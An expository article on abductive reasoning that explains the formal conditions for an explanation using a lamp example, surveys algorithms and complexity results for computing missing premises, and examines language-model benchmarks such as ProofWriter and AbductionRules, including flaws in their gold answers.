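# Inferring hidden premises: abductive reasoning benchmarks and synthetic abduction corpora from formal logic

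## What abduction is and what it needs that deduction does not

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons abductively, as does a mechanic who infers a flat battery from a silent engine. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term to distinguish this kind of inference from deduction, which derives what the given statements already guarantee, and from induction, which in its simplest form generalises from observed cases. Computer scientists later used abduction for fault finding, medical diagnosis, planning and interpreting ambiguous sentences. *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, by Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, surveys these applications and the logic itself. More recently, researchers have given language models abductive problems in which they must supply a fact or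 rule that a text leaves out. In 2023 the researchers who built the Formal Logic Deduction (FLD) corpus, a large set of deduction problems generated by a program from rules of proof, proposed generating abduction problems in much the same way.

### A lamp that is on

Suppose someone knows four things about a lamp:

1. The switch is on. (A)
2. If the switch is on, the circuit is closed. (A → B)
3. If the circuit is closed and the bulb works, the light is on. (B ∧ C → Q)
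4. If someone has fitted a new bulb, the bulb works. (D → C)

These four statements form the theory, T. A is a fact, since it holds without conditions. The other three are rules, each with an "if" part and a "then" part. (The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬, used below, means "not".) The person now looks up and sees that the light is on, which is Q. Does T account for that?

The conclusion about the light does not follow. A and the rule A → B give B, but the reasoning stops there because the rule for the light requires C as well as B. The rule D → C would give C only if D were already known.

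The same result follows from the definition of entailment. A theory entails a statement when the statement is true in every situation in which all of the theory is true. T fixes A and B as true, and its rules then permit four situations. In two of them the bulb works and the light is on, with or without a new bulb. In the third the bulb does not work but the light is on anyway, since rule 3 gives one way for the light to come on and does not exclude others. In the fourth the bulb does not work and the light is off. The fourth situation shows that T does not entail Q, and the other three show that T does not entail ¬Q.

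Q is therefore unknown, as are C and D. This follows from the open-world assumption, which treats a statement that cannot be proved as unknown rather than false. Many databases and logic programs follow the opposite convention and treat whatever they cannot prove as false. Under that convention, the bulb does not work and the light is off, so seeing the light on would contradict the theory. Under the open-world assumption, a missing premise could explain the observation.

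If the person now adds C, the two situations with a dead bulb drop out, and Q is true in both of those that remain. Logicians draw the derivation as a proof tree, with the conclusion as root and the premises as leaves:

```
Q
├── B ∧ C → Q
├── B
│   ├── A
│   └── A → B
└── C            (supplied)
```

Adding D would work just as well. C would then stop being a leaf and would follow from two leaves, D and D → C. Nobody can deduce C from what the person saw, though, because the bulb is dead in one of the three situations where T and Q are both true. The step from the light to the bulb is abduction because it goes beyond the evidence.

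### When a hypothesis explains an observation

Peirce gave this step a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces. The lamp example already uses his letters, C and A, so here O stands for the observation and H for the hypothesis. Someone observes a surprising fact, O. If H were true, O would be "a matter of course". Hence there is reason to suspect that H is true. Peirce held that we cannot say we believe such an explanation, "but only that it may be true".

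The formal definition makes "a matter of course" precise by reading it as entailment. H explains O, given T, when four conditions hold:

1. T does not entail O.
2. T together with H entails O.
3. T together with H is consistent, which means that at least one situation makes all of it true.
4. H belongs to the abducibles, the statements that one has agreed in advance to allow as hypotheses.

Kakas and colleagues start with only conditions 2 and 3 as a first approximation, then add the abducibles because those two conditions are too weak. Condition 1 appears in the longer list that Woods (2007), in *Ignorance and Semantic Tableaux*, calls the AKM model, after the initials of some of its supporters.

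Dropping a condition shows why it is needed. Without condition 1, one could ask for an explanation of B, the closed circuit, which T already entails. Any addition consistent with T, such as "the wall is green", would then count as an explanation, because B would still be entailed. Condition 3 rules out "the switch is off", or ¬A. T contains A, so adding ¬A produces a contradiction, and no situation makes all of the resulting theory true. Q then trivially holds in every situation where the theory is true, because there are none. The same reasoning shows that a contradictory theory entails every statement, including that the light is off. Without condition 3, ¬A would therefore count as an explanation of any observation.

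Condition 4 matters most because the other three admit hypotheses that explain nothing. The observation Q is itself one of these, since T does not entail Q, T with Q entails Q, and the two are consistent. The AKM list blocks this case separately by requiring that the hypothesis alone not entail the observation. But the rule A → Q, "if the switch is on, the light is on", meets that requirement too. It is consistent with T and yields Q in one step from A, yet it only restates the observation with a condition attached. To exclude it, one has to restrict hypotheses to facts or to some narrower class. Entailment is a poor stand-in for explanation, and Igor Douven remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that hardly any philosopher of science now thinks entailing a fact is sufficient for explaining it. The formal definition relies on whoever picks the abducibles to exclude hypotheses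 that entail the observation without explaining it.

That choice can change the answer. Kakas and colleagues want explanations to be causes rather than other effects, and they report that it is generally convenient to treat something as abducible only if it is not the conclusion of any rule. Under this convention, D explains the light but C does not, because C is the conclusion of rule 4. If every fact about the bulb is abducible, both C and D explain the light.

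### What abduction demands beyond deduction

Whether T with C entails Q is a deductive question, since all the premises are given and the answer is yes or no. In abduction, one starts from T and Q and has to find a statement that is not given. In the smallest case, this means going through a list of candidates. If the abducibles are A, B, C, D and their negations, there are eight candidates.

| Hypothesis | Entails Q with T? | Consistent with T? | Result |
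|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B | no | yes | fails: T entails it already |
| C | yes | yes | explains Q |
| D | yes | yes | explains Q |
| ¬A, or ¬B | yes, trivially | no | fails: contradiction |
| ¬C, or ¬D | no | yes | fails: leaves Q open |

Eight hypotheses are few, but a hypothesis can also combine several statements. With four basic statements, each of which a hypothesis may assert, deny or leave out, there are 3⁴ = 81 possibilities, counting the empty one. With twenty there are about 3.5 billion, and allowing rules as hypotheses adds more. Logicians have ways to reduce the search, such as running a proof backwards from the observation and collecting the statements it cannot prove. Each candidate still needs a deductive check and a consistency check, so abduction requires deduction as well as search.

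The table also contains two right answers. Kakas and colleagues treat this as the normal case, and give an example in which the answers are more clearly rivals. Either rain last night or a sprinkler would make the grass wet, and wet grass makes shoes wet. Someone whose shoes are wet may suppose either the rain or the sprinkler, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

So abduction needs a ranking, or at least a filter. The most common filter is minimality, which rules out any explanation that would still work with part of it removed. C and D together explain the light, but either alone would do, so the pair is not minimal. Another filter requires an explanation to be basic, meaning that no further hypothesis explains it. D passes and C does not, because D would explain C. The basic answer may not always be preferable, though. Given T, the bulb works whenever someone has fitted a new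 one, so C can never be less probable than D. A cautious reasoner therefore stops at C. Going on to D explains why the bulb works, but with a greater risk of being wrong.

Abduction also requires a readiness to withdraw conclusions. Deduction is monotonic, so a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. T entails B, and learning more about the lamp cannot change that. But suppose the person has abduced D and then learns that nobody fitted a new bulb. D must be withdrawn, though C survives. New information can also undermine D without contradicting it. If the person learns instead that someone cleaned the old bulb's contacts and that this makes it work, the enlarged theory entails Q without D. D is still consistent with the theory, but it is no longer needed to explain Q. Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday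 example. Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row, someone sees them jogging together, and one concludes that they have made up. Then it turns out that they are former business partners with money matters to settle. They may still have made up, but the jogging is no longer much of a reason to think so.

Some observations cannot be explained by adding premises. Aliseda (2007), in *Abductive Reasoning*, distinguishes a novel observation, which the theory leaves open, from an anomalous one, which conflicts with it. If the person had known all along that the bulb works and had found the light off, T with C would then entail Q, and ¬Q would contradict it. Adding premises cannot remove a contradiction, so one of the old statements would have to be given up. The four conditions cover only novel observations.

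Like abduction, induction goes beyond its premises, and new evidence can overturn it. The usual distinction, which Douven also adopts, is that induction appeals only to observed frequencies, whereas abduction appeals to what would explain the observation. If the lamp has lit on 96 of the last 100 tries, predicting that it will light on the next is inductive, and inferring that it lit tonight because of a new bulb is abductive. In Peirce's early scheme, induction infers the rule from the case and the result, and abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. The boundary is not sharp. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may conclude that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what they have seen, and Douven counts that as abduction.

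### Generating hypotheses and choosing among them

So far "abduction" has covered both finding C and D and preferring one to the other, but philosophers have used the word for each separately. For Peirce, abduction was the process of forming explanatory hypotheses, which deduction and induction then tested. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise of Peirce's schema, "if H were true", so whoever uses the schema must have thought of H beforehand. The inference therefore cannot be the source of the new idea. This seems right, and it also applies to the formal definition, whose four conditions test a hypothesis that somebody already has.

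Gilbert Harman's 1965 account concerns the other activity, which he called inference to the best explanation. One infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Several hypotheses will usually fit the evidence, so the inference is warranted only if one can reject the others. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, notes that Harman was concerned with warranted inference, whereas scientists often propose an explanation before they have ruled out its rivals, or even thought of any. Defining "abduction" to include the comparison would therefore misdescribe what these scientists do.

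Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, refined the slogan to say that people infer the best of the available competing explanations, and only if it is good enough. "Best" can mean likeliest, the explanation most probably true, or loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but tells us almost nothing. Lipton argues that the theory needs the idea that people use loveliness to judge likeliness, because "people infer what they judge likeliest" is close to a truism. "The bulb works" is also a fairly empty explanation, though less so than the dormative power, and "someone fitted a new bulb" is lovelier.

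Choosing the best explanation, unlike generating explanations, is limited by the candidates available, and the best of them may be what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Whether Lipton's account also covers generating the candidates depends partly on how one reads it. Campos (2011), in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's Inference to the best explanation*, argues that Lipton's account covers both generation and evaluation, while Peirce's covers only generation. Aliseda separates the two processes for logical analysis, though she grants that a complete picture of abduction needs both, and she says that her own logic does not deal with inference to the best explanation.

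Woods objects more radically that there is nothing abductive in finding a statement that makes T entail O. Formally, this is just how one repairs an enthymeme, a deductive argument that leaves a premise unstated. On Woods's view, abduction is a response to ignorance, in which the reasoner does not know whether H is true, adopts it as a conjecture to act on, and is still ignorant afterwards. Aliseda answers that the two models are complementary, and that with the extra conditions in place the inference is never fully deductive in any interesting case. Woods's complaint is at least a fair warning for a test of missing premises. Someone who fills the gap in the lamp proof with C has repaired a deduction, but the repair is no evidence either way about whether they would hold C as a guess and drop it if the evidence turned.

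Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) propose in their survey *Wiring the 'Why'* that abduction be treated as generation followed by selection, and they sort existing language model benchmarks by which part each covers. The lamp example can be adapted to any of these benchmarks. In a generation task, the model receives T and Q and must supply the missing fact, or it must supply the rule B ∧ C → Q when that is hidden. In a selection task, it must choose the better explanation from "the bulb works" and "the switch is off". In other tasks, it must judge whether a single hypothesis is plausible.

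Selecting a hypothesis and generating one are different abilities. A model can get the selection task right by detecting that "the switch is off" contradicts T, without being able to produce C unprompted. The selection task also guarantees that a good answer is on the list, which nobody can count on outside the test. A generation task gives no such help, but its score depends on the gold answer, which is the answer or set of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. If the gold answer is D alone, a model that replies C gets no credit, even though C may well meet all four conditions.

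The tests also differ in whether the theory is written down. In ART, a 2020 set of short everyday stories, the model picks the event that best connects two observations. The background knowledge is unstated, so a program cannot check entailment or consistency, and the standard is human judgment of plausibility. In AbductionRules and the abductive part of ProofWriter, the rules are explicit, and a program can in principle check whether the proposed fact completes the proof. Salimi and colleagues trace the field's mixed results partly to such differences. They cite Luo and colleagues (2023), who found that abduction is the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models, and Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues (2025), who found that models often struggle with abduction while doing well at deduction. Both findings can be correct, because Luo and colleagues used commonsense selection and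 formal fact completion, while Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues had models judge claims against evidence.

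## How missing premises are computed in formal logic

A program can use the four conditions for an explanation to check a proposed hypothesis. Generating abduction problems in bulk also requires a program that finds hypotheses, to determine whether each problem has one correct answer or several. Such a program can test candidates one by one, reason backwards from the observation, or extract the explanations from a failed proof.

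### Testing candidates one by one

The simplest method uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A solver can also test entailment, because T entails Q exactly when T and ¬Q cannot be true together. The method should first check T with ¬Q once, to confirm that T does not already entail Q. Each candidate H then takes at most two solver calls. The first call checks T, H and ¬Q. If they can all be true together, the light could still be off, so H fails. Otherwise T and H entail Q, and the second call checks whether T and H contradict each other. If they do not, H is an explanation.

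Reynolds, Barbosa and colleagues built this loop into the solver CVC4 in *Scalable Algorithms for Abduction via Enumerative Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) and added a shortcut. When a candidate fails the first test, the solver returns a situation in which T and the candidate are true and the goal is false, and the program saves it. Any later candidate that is true in that situation fails for the same reason, and evaluating a formula in one known situation takes far less computation than calling the solver.

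Suppose the program tries A, ¬A, B, ¬B, C, ¬C, D and ¬D on the lamp, in that order. A fails, and the solver returns the situation in which the switch is on, the circuit is closed, the bulb is dead, nobody has fitted a new one and the light is off. The program saves this situation. B, ¬C and ¬D are true in it, so the program rejects them without calling the solver. The other four candidates are false in it and go to the solver. ¬A and ¬B rule out ¬Q, but only because they contradict T, so they fail. C and D rule out ¬Q and are consistent with T, so each explains why the light is on. The eight candidates take nine solver calls instead of twelve. One saved situation is enough because the lamp theory leaves only one way for the light to be off.

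### Working backwards from the observation

Enumeration makes calls to test the switch and the circuit, which are not missing. A program can avoid this by trying to prove the observation and noting where the proof gets stuck. *Explanation and Prediction* (Poole, 1989) gives an algorithm of this kind for Theorist, a system in which the user supplies facts and a set of possible hypotheses. Theorist tries to prove the observation from the facts and hypotheses, and collects the hypotheses that the proof uses. It then tries to prove the negation of each one in turn from the facts and the hypotheses it has already accepted. If all these attempts fail, the collected hypotheses are consistent with the facts and explain the observation.

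Abductive logic programming, which Kakas and colleagues survey, organises the same idea into three parts. The program holds the facts and rules. The abducible predicates are the kinds of statement that the system may assume. The integrity constraints are conditions that no explanation may violate. For the lamp, the program is T, and D is the only abducible, since it is the only unknown that no rule concludes. The system chains backwards like this:

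```
Q   rule 3 requires B and C
B   rule 2 requires A
A   is a fact
C   rule 4 requires D
D   has no fact and no rule, but is abducible: assume D
```

If C is also abducible, the system can stop one line earlier and assume C, so it finds both explanations without considering A or B as hypotheses. Both are consistent with T, because T contains only positive facts and rules that lead from positive conditions to a positive conclusion, and the situation in which everything is true satisfies them all. The consistency check matters only when the theory contains negative information, which integrity constraints supply. Suppose the program also contains the fact that the only spare bulb is still in its box, and a constraint that nobody can have fitted a new bulb while it is there. The system still reaches D but must now reject it, so if D is the only abducible, the system finds no explanation for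 the light.

Gold answers computed with such a system can be wrong under the open-world assumption, which logic programs do not usually follow and abductive logic programming adopts only for the abducibles. If C is not abducible, and rule 4 is the only rule that concludes it, the bulb works in the program only if someone has fitted a new one. C and D are then equivalent, but under the open-world assumption they differ because an old bulb may also work.

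Simple backward chaining also uses each rule in only one direction, from conclusion to conditions. Suppose the theory contains only A → B, where A means the switch is on and B means the circuit is closed, and the observation is ¬A. Enumeration finds the hypothesis ¬B, because ¬B and the rule together entail ¬A. Simple backward chaining finds nothing, because no rule concludes ¬A. This is arguably an advantage, since the open circuit results from the switch being off and does not explain it.

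### Reading explanations off a failed proof

Tableau methods, which Aliseda uses in her logic of abduction, start from the attempt to prove Q by contradiction. A tableau assumes T and ¬Q and splits each rule into the ways in which it can be true. A → B, for example, is true if A is false or B is true. A branch closes when it contains both a statement and its negation. If every branch closes, T entails Q. For the lamp, one branch stays open:

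```
A, ¬Q
├── ¬A            closed
└── B
    ├── ¬B        closed
    ├── Q         closed
    └── ¬C
        ├── C     closed
        └── ¬D    open
```

The open branch contains A, ¬Q, B, ¬C and ¬D, which is the situation that the enumerating program saved. Adding the opposite of any of these statements closes the branch, so the candidates are ¬A, Q, ¬B, C and D. ¬A and ¬B contradict T, and Q is the observation itself, which leaves C and D. When several branches stay open, a hypothesis has to close all of them. If T did not contain A, for instance, C alone would not be enough, and the hypothesis would need both A and C.

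Computing implicates gives the same list. An implicate of a theory is a statement, or several statements joined by "or", that the theory entails. It is prime if no stronger implicate entails it. T with H entails Q exactly when T with ¬Q entails ¬H, so one can find H by negating what T with ¬Q entails. The prime implicates of T with ¬Q are A, B, ¬C, ¬D and ¬Q, and their negations are the five candidates from the tableau. GPiD, a tool that Reynolds and colleagues use for comparison, generates implicates in this way for much richer theories.

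### The weakest explanation

Q appeared among the candidates both times, and this is no accident of the example. Take any H that yields Q when added to T, and consider a situation in which H is true. If all of T is true there, so is Q. If some statement of T is false there, the conditional "if all of T, then Q" is true anyway, because its "if" part is false. In either case the conditional holds, so every H that yields Q must entail this statement, W:

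W = (A ∧ (A → B) ∧ (B ∧ C → Q) ∧ (D → C)) → Q

W and T together also entail Q, in a single step of deduction. Every other explanation entails W, so W is the weakest explanation. But when T is true, W is true exactly when Q is, so W adds only that the light is on.

W is consistent with T whenever Q is. If hypotheses may take any form, every novel observation therefore has an explanation, but a worthless one. Infinitely many similar explanations exist, because F → Q also explains Q for any F that T entails. The earlier example, "If the switch is on, the light is on," has this form.

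Ranking the explanations does not exclude W and its relatives. Preferring explanations without unnecessary assumptions does not exclude W, because W is a single statement with no separate assumption to drop. Preferring weak hypotheses ranks W first, and so does preferring probable ones, because someone who has seen the light is certain of Q and, given T, also of W. Only a restriction on the form of hypotheses excludes W and its relatives. If only facts other than Q may be hypotheses, the weakest explanation of the light is C.

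### Which explanation to prefer

Even with a restricted language, the program returns both C and D. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose between them, and these methods give different answers in the lamp example.

| Preference | Rule | Choice for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest assumptions | count the assumed statements | C and D tie |
| No redundant part | nothing can be removed without losing the explanation | C and D both pass; C with D fails |
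| Least presumptive | prefer E₁ to E₂ if T with E₂ entails E₁ | C |
| Most basic | prefer what no further hypothesis explains | D |
| Lowest weighted cost | add up the costs of assumptions and rules | depends on the costs |
| Most probable | prefer the likeliest hypothesis given T | C, or a tie |

Poole cannot think of a situation in which one would want an explanation with a redundant part. He also proves that if some explanation is true, then a minimal explanation, one with no redundant parts, is true as well. Poole rejects choosing the explanation with the fewest assumptions, because this would always favor one rare disease over two common ones. The number of assumptions also depends on wording, since merging two statements into one changes the count.

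The least presumptive explanation is the one that commits the reasoner to least. Poole's example has the same structure as C and D. A broken leg makes the leg sore, and a broken tibia is a broken leg. Given only a sore leg, the least presumptive explanation is that the leg is broken, since there is no evidence yet that the break is in the tibia. Sometimes no least presumptive explanation exists, for example when each hypothesis in an infinite series is weaker than the one before. The least presumptive explanation can also be uninteresting. If someone borrows logic books and writes computer programs, the least presumptive explanation is that they are interested in logic and also in computer science. An interest in formal AI presumes more, but it would explain both habits with one assumption. Poole grants that finding the root cause may sometimes be better than giving the weakest explanation,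 which is the argument for choosing D.

Weighted costs let the user choose between deeper and more cautious explanations. Stickel (1991), in *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations*, assigns costs to both the rules and the statements that may be assumed. Suppose assuming C costs 10, assuming D costs 6 and using rule 4 costs 1. Leaving out the other rules, which cost the same either way, the explanation that assumes D has the lower total, 7 against 10. If rule 4 costs 5 instead, that total rises to 11 and assuming C has the lower cost. Stickel argues that the right policy depends on the task. For interpreting sentences, he proposes "least specific abduction" in place of the forms that earlier researchers used for diagnosis and design. This seems sensible, because a mechanic wants to know which part to replace, whereas a listener who assumes more than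 a speaker's words require will often be wrong.

Ranking hypotheses by probability also depends on how they are stated. Given T, D entails C, so D can never be more probable than C. A meaningful comparison needs mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as "someone fitted a new bulb" and "the bulb works and nobody fitted a new one". The second is more probable if the lamp was working yesterday, but the first may be more probable if it was dead.

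A preference for simple explanations can also pass over the one that readers find obvious. Ng and Mooney (1990) discuss the pair of sentences "John was happy. The exam was easy." Assuming that John is an optimist would explain his mood but leave the exam unconnected. Most people assume instead that he did well in the exam, because that connects the two sentences. None of the preferences in the table directly favors explanations that make such connections.

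### What the search costs

The lamp example uses propositional logic, where statements have no inner structure. In 1995 Eiter and Gottlob showed that deciding whether an explanation exists in this logic is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* restates this result. The problem is hard for two reasons. The number of possible hypotheses grows exponentially, as it did for the lamp, and the two checks on each hypothesis are themselves hard in general. An ordinary NP-complete problem has only the first difficulty, since one can check a proposed solution quickly.

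Eiter and Gottlob showed that the problem drops to NP-complete for Horn theories, where each rule has only positive conditions and at most one positive conclusion, as in the lamp theory. Both checks become fast, but the search through combinations remains.

Finding an explanation is easier still when the theory has no negative information, as with the lamp, and the hypotheses are positive facts. The program can assume all the abducibles at once, which cannot cause a contradiction, and test whether Q follows. If it does, the program removes assumptions one at a time, putting each back if Q no longer follows without it. This leaves an explanation with no redundant part. For the lamp, the program ends with C if it tries to remove D first, and with D if it tries to remove C first. A generator that computes a single gold answer this way therefore makes an arbitrary choice unless the removal order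 was chosen for a reason.

Abduction is much harder in full first-order logic, which adds "all", "some" and statements about individuals. Entailment there is only semi-decidable. If T and H together entail O, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if they do not, the search may run forever. Consistency is not even semi-decidable. A proof search will eventually find a contradiction in any inconsistent theory, so if another program could always confirm consistency, running the two side by side would decide whether any given theory is consistent. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Hence no program can confirm every first-order hypothesis that really is an explanation.

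*Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories* (Eiter, Gottlob and Leone, 1995) shows that abduction from theories whose rules may have exceptions becomes decidable if only the named individuals exist and different names stand for different individuals. Its complexity is still exponentially higher than in the propositional case. For logic programs whose statements have variables, *On the Complexity of Abduction* (Marek, Nerode and Remmel, 1996) finds the general problem very complex but some classes much simpler. A corpus generator can choose its own logic, so it can stay within a fragment where both checks always finish.

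### Abduct search in cvc5

cvc5, the successor to CVC4, is a solver that combines logic with theories of numbers, text strings and other data. Its users can ask for an explanation directly. They assert the theory and issue the command get-abduct with a name for the answer, the goal and, if they wish, a grammar that sets out which formulas may serve as hypotheses. The solver calls its answer an "abduct". Without a grammar, it searches all the formulas of the relevant theory.

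Reynolds and colleagues illustrate the search with whole numbers. The theory is y ≥ 0, and the goal is x + y + z ≥ 0. The basic loop tries simple inequalities and succeeds at the ninth, x + z ≥ 0. A second procedure pools failed formulas and tries to combine them. It records combinations that contradict the theory to avoid retrying them. It needs only five formulas, but it returns x ≥ 0 ∧ z ≥ 0, which assumes more than necessary. An incremental mode joins successive answers with "or" to obtain weaker and weaker ones. In an unrestricted language, the limit of that process is the goal itself.

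A larger test used 26,593 abduction problems made from existing solver benchmarks, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The basic loop solved 13,329 and the pooling procedure 13,628. The pooling procedure solved 92% of the string problems but only 14% of those with nonlinear arithmetic. A problem counted as solved if either method found any formula that entails the goal and is consistent with the theory, whether or not a person would regard it as an explanation.

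Another of their experiments resembles an abduction generator. They took minimal contradictory sets of formulas, which become consistent if any member is removed. From each set, they removed the largest formula, made the negation of another the goal, and kept the rest as the theory. The solver had to replace the removed formula with one at least as weak. The basic loop did so in all 2,546 string problems, where the formulas were short, but in only 86 of the 781 nonlinear problems and 6 of the 97 in linear arithmetic, even though every problem was built to have a solution.

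A solver can return a correct abduct that a person would be unlikely to offer as the missing premise. The documentation of SBV, a programming library that passes problems to solvers, includes an example in which x ≥ 0 and the goal is x + y ≥ 2. The first abduct is y = 2, although y ≥ 2 would also work and assumes less. The next is y = 1 and y ≤ x.

A narrower grammar reduces such answers and also saves time. *Proof Assistance and Repair in Crux*, by the software company Galois, describes using cvc5 to suggest assumptions that would complete failed proofs about programs. Galois' tool, Crux, allows every formula in the relevant theory, and the company warns that the search may spend too long on candidates that don't interest the user, such as ones involving division. Restricting the search can have a large effect. GPiD, which builds hypotheses from a ready-made list of simple statements, solved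 193 of 400 problems when it could combine them freely and 398 when Reynolds and colleagues limited it to one statement at a time.

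## Benchmarks that ask for a missing fact

A program that can compute missing premises can also generate questions about them. It translates the theory and the observation into English, keeps the hypotheses as the gold answers, and prompts a model for what is missing. In the simplest tests of this kind, the model is given every rule and has to supply one fact, such as "Dave is smart". A theorem prover can check whatever the model proposes, but the list of gold answers may still be wrong, and a model may find the answers through some regularity in how the program builds the questions.

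### ProofWriter: every fact that works

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) turned RuleTaker, a set of deduction problems, into a test that asks for a missing fact. RuleTaker's small theories are generated in Datalog, a logical language of facts and if–then rules, and then translated into English. In Datalog, a statement holds if the theory contains it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. For abduction, Tafjord and colleagues used an open-world version, which also allows negative facts.

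Their procedure enumerates candidates as the solver did for the lamp, but for every possible observation. For each theory, they listed all the statements that can be made from its names and attributes. Each statement that the theory leaves unproved serves as an observation. They paired each observation with each candidate fact and used a theorem prover to test whether the theory and the candidate together imply the observation. They then turned the successful pairs into English with templates and put all the candidates that explain the same observation into one list. The model receives the theory and the observation and must reproduce the whole list. The observation itself does not count as an explanation. If no single fact is enough, the right answer is "None".

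The appendix prints one item in full. Its facts are that Anne is white, Charlie is young, Dave is round and Erin is quiet. Its rules hold for anyone:

1. rough ∧ young → blue
2. rough ∧ white → smart
3. smart → rough
4. white → smart
5. young → smart
6. smart → rough (the same as rule 3)

Four people and seven attributes make 28 positive statements. Nine follow from the theory, which leaves 19 possible observations with 18 candidates each, or 342 pairs for the prover to test. The observation in the printed item is that Dave is rough, and the answer correctly lists two facts, "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". Rule 3 makes Dave rough if he is smart, and rule 5 makes him smart if he is young.

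Checking by hand gives a third answer, "Dave is white", which Tafjord and colleagues do not list. If Dave is white, rule 4 makes him smart and rule 3 then makes him rough. This fact does not follow from the theory, and it cannot contradict the theory, which contains no negation. It therefore meets the same conditions as "Dave is young" and takes the same number of steps. The remaining candidates, that he is blue or quiet, do not make him rough, so there are three answers in total.

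The mistake may be in the printed rules or in the program that compiled the answers, and one example can't show how common it is. But if the dataset contains the same list, a model that names all three facts fails the exact-match test, while one that misses the unlisted fact passes. A model trained on such lists also learns to leave out correct answers. Exhaustive enumeration should prevent such omissions, so this mistake is a good reason to check any set of gold answers with a second, independent prover.

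A gold list can also include facts that are not valid explanations. Tafjord and colleagues describe a test of entailment but no test of consistency. Another theory in their appendix contains the fact that the lion is not big, along with the rules that whatever chases the lion is big and whatever is big visits the dog. If the observation is that the lion visits the dog, the only single facts that yield it are that the lion is big and that the lion chases itself, because no other rule leads to that observation. Both facts imply that the lion is big, which contradicts the theory. A test of entailment alone would accept both, but the four conditions for an explanation exclude them, so the right answer is "None".

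Datalog also uses each rule in only one direction, as simple backward chaining does. The gold answer for the observation "Dave is not smart" is therefore "None", but a model that reasons in ordinary logic would reply "Dave is not rough".

One clear advantage of asking for every fact is that nobody has to choose between the least presumptive explanation, "Dave is smart", and the two more basic ones.

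Tafjord and colleagues trained T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on D3-Ab, a set of abduction questions from theories whose deduction questions need proofs of up to three steps. On 7,067 new questions of the same kind, the model reached an F1 score of 97.4%. (F1 combines the share of the model's facts that are right with the share of the right facts that it found.) Its list of facts was exactly right for 94.5% of the questions. On D5-Ab, which comes from theories that support longer proofs, its F1 was 97.3%.

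Easy items raise these averages a lot. The table shows the share of gold answers the model found, grouped by the length of the proof that the missing fact completes.

| Steps in the completed proof | D3-Ab: gold answers | found | D5-Ab: gold answers | found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" is right | 2,155 | 97.7% | 2,170 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 4,813 | 98.5% | 4,731 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 96.2% | 1,986 | 96.2% |
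| 3 | 688 | 90.3% | 915 | 92.8% |
| 4 | 153 | 75.8% | 330 | 82.7% |
| 5 | 19 | 36.8% | 96 | 78.1% |

About two thirds of the missing facts in D3-Ab complete a one-step proof. Recall falls steadily as proofs get longer, although the lowest figure, 36.8%, is based on only 19 facts, of which 7 were recovered.

The model did worse on hand-written theories that it had not seen in training. It made no mistakes on a textbook puzzle about birds but did worse on toy electrical circuits. The main text reports 64% F1 on one set of circuit rules, but the lowest score in the appendix's detailed results is 81.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Neither figure accounts for how often "None" is the correct answer. The 3,940 hand-written questions average 0.24 missing facts each, so the answer to at least three quarters of them is "None". A program that always answered "None" would therefore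 score about 75% or more on exact match, compared with 83.5% for the trained model.

### AbductionRules: one fact, one step

Young, Bao and colleagues (2022) gave each item in *AbductionRules* one gold answer because they wanted models to prefer simple explanations, which a model never learns to do if it has to list every explanation. They also wanted single-step explanations, because one can always ask for a further explanation of the answer.

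Every rule has three conditions, and the animal or person in question satisfies exactly two of them. In one item, the observation is that the squirrel is round, and under one rule, anything smart, kind and quiet is round. The facts include that the squirrel is kind and quiet, so the answer is "The squirrel is smart." The rule has the same form as the lamp's third rule, with one more condition. No rule in this item has a conclusion that is a condition of another rule, so the rules can't be chained to give a second answer like "Dave is white".

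Young and colleagues generated items about animals and items about people, and made them harder in stages to remove clues unrelated to the logic. In the easiest version, every sentence has a fixed position. The next version shuffles the sentences, and the third ("Simple") words each rule in one of 96 ways. The hardest version adds distractors, statements that the intended proof does not use. Each rule about a single individual gets two rival rules with the same conclusion. One rival replaces a condition the individual satisfies with one it does not, and the other replaces all three conditions.

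An item about a woman called Fiona has rivals of this kind. She is high, strong and heavy, and the observation is that she is huge. Three rules conclude "huge":

- big ∧ high ∧ strong → huge (one condition missing)
- thin ∧ big ∧ strong → huge (two missing)
- poor ∧ small ∧ nice → huge (three missing)

The gold answer is "Fiona is big." "Fiona is thin and big" would also imply that she is huge, but "thin" is redundant.

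An untrained T5 model answered no items correctly. After training on one version, T5 models scored 100% on new items of that version, but the model trained on Simple items about people scored only 25.6% when the items included the rival rules. Picking one of the three rules at random and naming one of its unmet conditions would be right half the time, so this model had not learned to look for the rule with the fewest unmet conditions.

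In the reverse test, the model trained on people with rival rules scored 100% on such items but 26.8% on the Simple ones, which should be easier. The rival rules may have supplied a clue. In the Fiona item, "big" and "strong" each occur in two of the three rules, and "strong" is a known fact, so a model could pick "big" without comparing how many conditions each rule lacks. The same shortcut finds the missing condition for all four groups of rules in that item, but it fails when there are no rival rules. Young and colleagues conclude that all their models exploited the structure of the data to some degree. They suggest that the animal models did better because some animal rules, those that relate two animals, had no rivals.

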